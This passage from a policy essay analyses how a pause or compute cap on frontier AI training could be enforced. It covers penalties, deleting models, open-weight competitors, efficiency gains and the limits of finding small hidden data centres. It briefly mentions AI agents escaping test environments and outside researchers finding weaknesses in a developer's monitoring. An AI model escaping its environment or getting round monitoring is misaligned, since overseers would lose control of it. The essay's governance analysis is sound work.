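If the penalty were measured in time, no one would have to estimate the lead's value in money. Suppose Larkfield used a new model for research 30 days too early. With the same error rates, a ban on new training runs would have to last at least 30/0.45, or about 67 days, to cancel the expected gain from cheating. Evaluators already inside the company could check that the chips weren't training anything. A ban of the same length would automatically set the company back further when the race was faster.

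A court could also order a developer to destroy the illegal model. In 2021, the FTC similarly made the photo app company Everalbum delete algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. But Barnett calls verifying that a model has been deleted an unsolved problem. Training spreads copies across many chips and saves more along the way, so a developer that had deleted every copy might still be unable to prove it.

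Large companies do not always obey court orders promptly, either. In 2021 a federal judge in California ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways to pay. The order took effect in January 2024, after appeals, and in April 2025 the judge found that Apple had wilfully violated it. Judges can punish defiance with escalating fines and, in serious cases, jail, which makes a court order stronger than a single fine. But an AI developer could release several models in the time it took to enforce the Apple order.

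### Developers outside the arrangement

A pact among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would not bind developers that never joined. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. If the pact's members started with that lead and worked at a fraction v of the outsiders' current pace, outsiders who kept that pace would catch up in 4/(1 − v) months.

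| Members' speed | Months until outsiders catch up | Months of progress the members have given up by then |
|---|---|---|
| Halted | 4 | 4 |
| Half speed | 8 | 4 |
| Three-quarters speed | 16 | 4 |

The members can spread the slowdown over a longer period, but they can give up only four months of progress before they lose their lead. To keep the lead for a year, they could slow down by at most a third. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is several times what this lead allows.

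The simple model leaves out how much outsiders learn from the leaders by reading their research and training on their models' answers. If half of the outsiders' progress depended on the leaders' progress, a complete halt by the leaders would cut the outsiders' pace in half, and the lead would last eight months. Chip shortages could make it last longer, especially the lead over Chinese developers subject to American export controls.

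Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It leaves out the possibility that customers, investors and researchers could move to developers that were still advancing. A Capgemini study cited by Khaleej Times found that 59% of executives at large companies already planned to use more open-weight models over the next year, as AI costs exceeded their budgets. The four-month lag also doesn't cover Meta. If Meta's Muse models have reached the frontier, the members have no lead over Meta to give up.

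Governments could press countries to join an agreement by restricting trade with those that don't. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Every country eventually joined. Governments could restrict trade in AI chips in the same way. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include export controls on AI chips, and one would also restrict outsiders' access to cloud computing. This would work best against countries that can't make enough advanced chips themselves. It would do much less about models that people have already downloaded.

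### How a compute limit ages

A rule that works against members and outsiders today can fail later, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose a dangerous capability now takes 10²⁶ operations. If efficiency improves threefold a year, after two years it takes

10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The table also shows how many chips a 90-day run would then need, if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Sixtyfold is the highest estimate Barnett cites.

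| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after two years | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| Sixtyfold | 2.8 × 10²² | 9 |

If the limit stayed at 10²⁶, developers could legally build much more capable models each year. To keep blocking the same level of capability, the rule-maker would have to lower the limit as fast as efficiency improved. The rule would then cover more and more firms, and eventually university laboratories.

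A lower compute limit would also be harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten define an enforcement breaking point as the level of compute at which a method of enforcement stops working. A lower limit makes monitoring chips in declared data centres more expensive, but the monitoring still works because inspectors can check each chip and cut the power if necessary. Tracking new chips also remains possible while so few factories make them.

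The search for undeclared chips fails first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. A site with 10,000 H100 chips needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Searching for smaller sites also means checking many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres large enough for 10,000 H100s, but 10,000 to 30,000 large enough for 100.

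They estimate that this search would stop working once a dangerous run needed fewer than roughly 10,000 chips. In the example, the run would reach that point after about 13 months if efficiency improved threefold a year, or about 8 months if it improved sixfold. Even today, a cheat with 10,000 chips could complete the run in about 290 days.

This threshold is quite uncertain because it rests on one study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that tried to hide a site might manage it with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. If inspectors can't find such a site and nobody informs on it, the chance of a ruling against the cheat is close to zero, so even a huge penalty has little effect.

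### Which powers do governments lose?

Barnett extends this argument from compute limits to almost everything a government would need to restrain AI. He lists 15 ways governments could lose that ability and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The table groups some of the main ones.

| Power | What weakens it | Can governments recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding AI chips | Smuggling, sales to many small buyers and secret military sites | With difficulty |
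| Relying on a compute limit | More efficient training, and training spread across small sites | Almost impossible after efficiency gains, difficult after distributed training |
| Containing a dangerous model | Anyone training or publishing one | Almost impossible |
| Winning political support | Dependence on AI and lobbying by its makers | Difficult once society depends on AI, but lobbying is reversible |

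Barnett thinks nobody will recognise the point of no return until it has passed, so he wants governments to act before they decide whether to restrain AI. They could find existing stockpiles of chips, require new chips to prove their location to work, and steer small buyers towards cloud services instead of hardware. These measures would cost far less than a halt, and governments could use them against smuggling even if they never ordered one.

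His weakest premise is that existing models aren't catastrophically dangerous. He needs it because his plan would restrict training but let people keep using existing models. Yet he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help build a directly harmful one, or if someone could modify it to do so. The research speed-up at Anthropic and the help Mythos 5 could give attackers suggest that some models may already qualify.

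Barnett could reply that this help isn't yet "substantial" or that the resulting models won't be catastrophic. If he is wrong about either, part of the window would, by his own account, already have closed, because restricting training would no longer be enough. Governments would also have to monitor how people use existing models, some of which run on only a few chips.

He also assumes that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be willing to punish other countries. That doesn't follow, because a pause at home costs money, whereas an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

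Governments can also gain power over time. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates in November. Incidents like the Hugging Face attack could build support for restraint while chips spread and training gets cheaper. This makes the best moment to act harder to identify, though it doesn't refute Barnett's technical argument.

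### What could a temporary delay buy?

A temporary restraint can still be useful. A one-year limit could end before most of the technical problems above became unmanageable, at least if efficiency improved no faster than threefold a year. A two-year limit would be harder to enforce, and either would need cooperation from outsiders who could otherwise catch up with the members in months.

The main benefit would be time to study one generation of models before building the next. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, said that the time between generations is "measured in weeks" (Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*). A year would let researchers investigate why agents escape their test environments, try repairs and give outside evaluators time to attack the repaired systems. Outside testing matters because METR and Redwood found weaknesses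 in OpenAI's monitoring after the company had tightened its controls.

Software owners could spend a year fixing the flaws that current models can find, before more capable models find others. Regulators could hire inspectors and test chip-monitoring devices.

A year is a short time to reach an international agreement. Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. The first took nine years to negotiate, from 1982 to 1991. New START took about a year, but its negotiators could build on the earlier treaty. An AI delay would be more likely to produce a lasting agreement if governments had already tested some of the inspection methods.

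The delay would also postpone whatever good the next models might do, including in medicine and cyberdefence. This is easier to justify if the delay has a purpose that outsiders can check. Before it began, the participants could name the safety tests they wanted to pass, fund the work and decide who would judge the results. If a developer spent the year on unrelated work, such as improving its sales software, the delay would postpone the race without making it safer.

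How the delay ends also matters. Suppose a compute cap lasts two years, and each year efficiency triples and developers double their stock of chips. When the cap ends, the largest possible training run would use 3² × 2² = 36 times as much effective compute as at the start. If developers used all of it at once, they would skip the intermediate models that might have revealed new dangers. The rule-maker could instead raise the cap in steps, perhaps doubling effective compute each time and requiring new tests before the next increase. Reaching 36 times the starting level would take just over five doublings, or more than a year at three months each.
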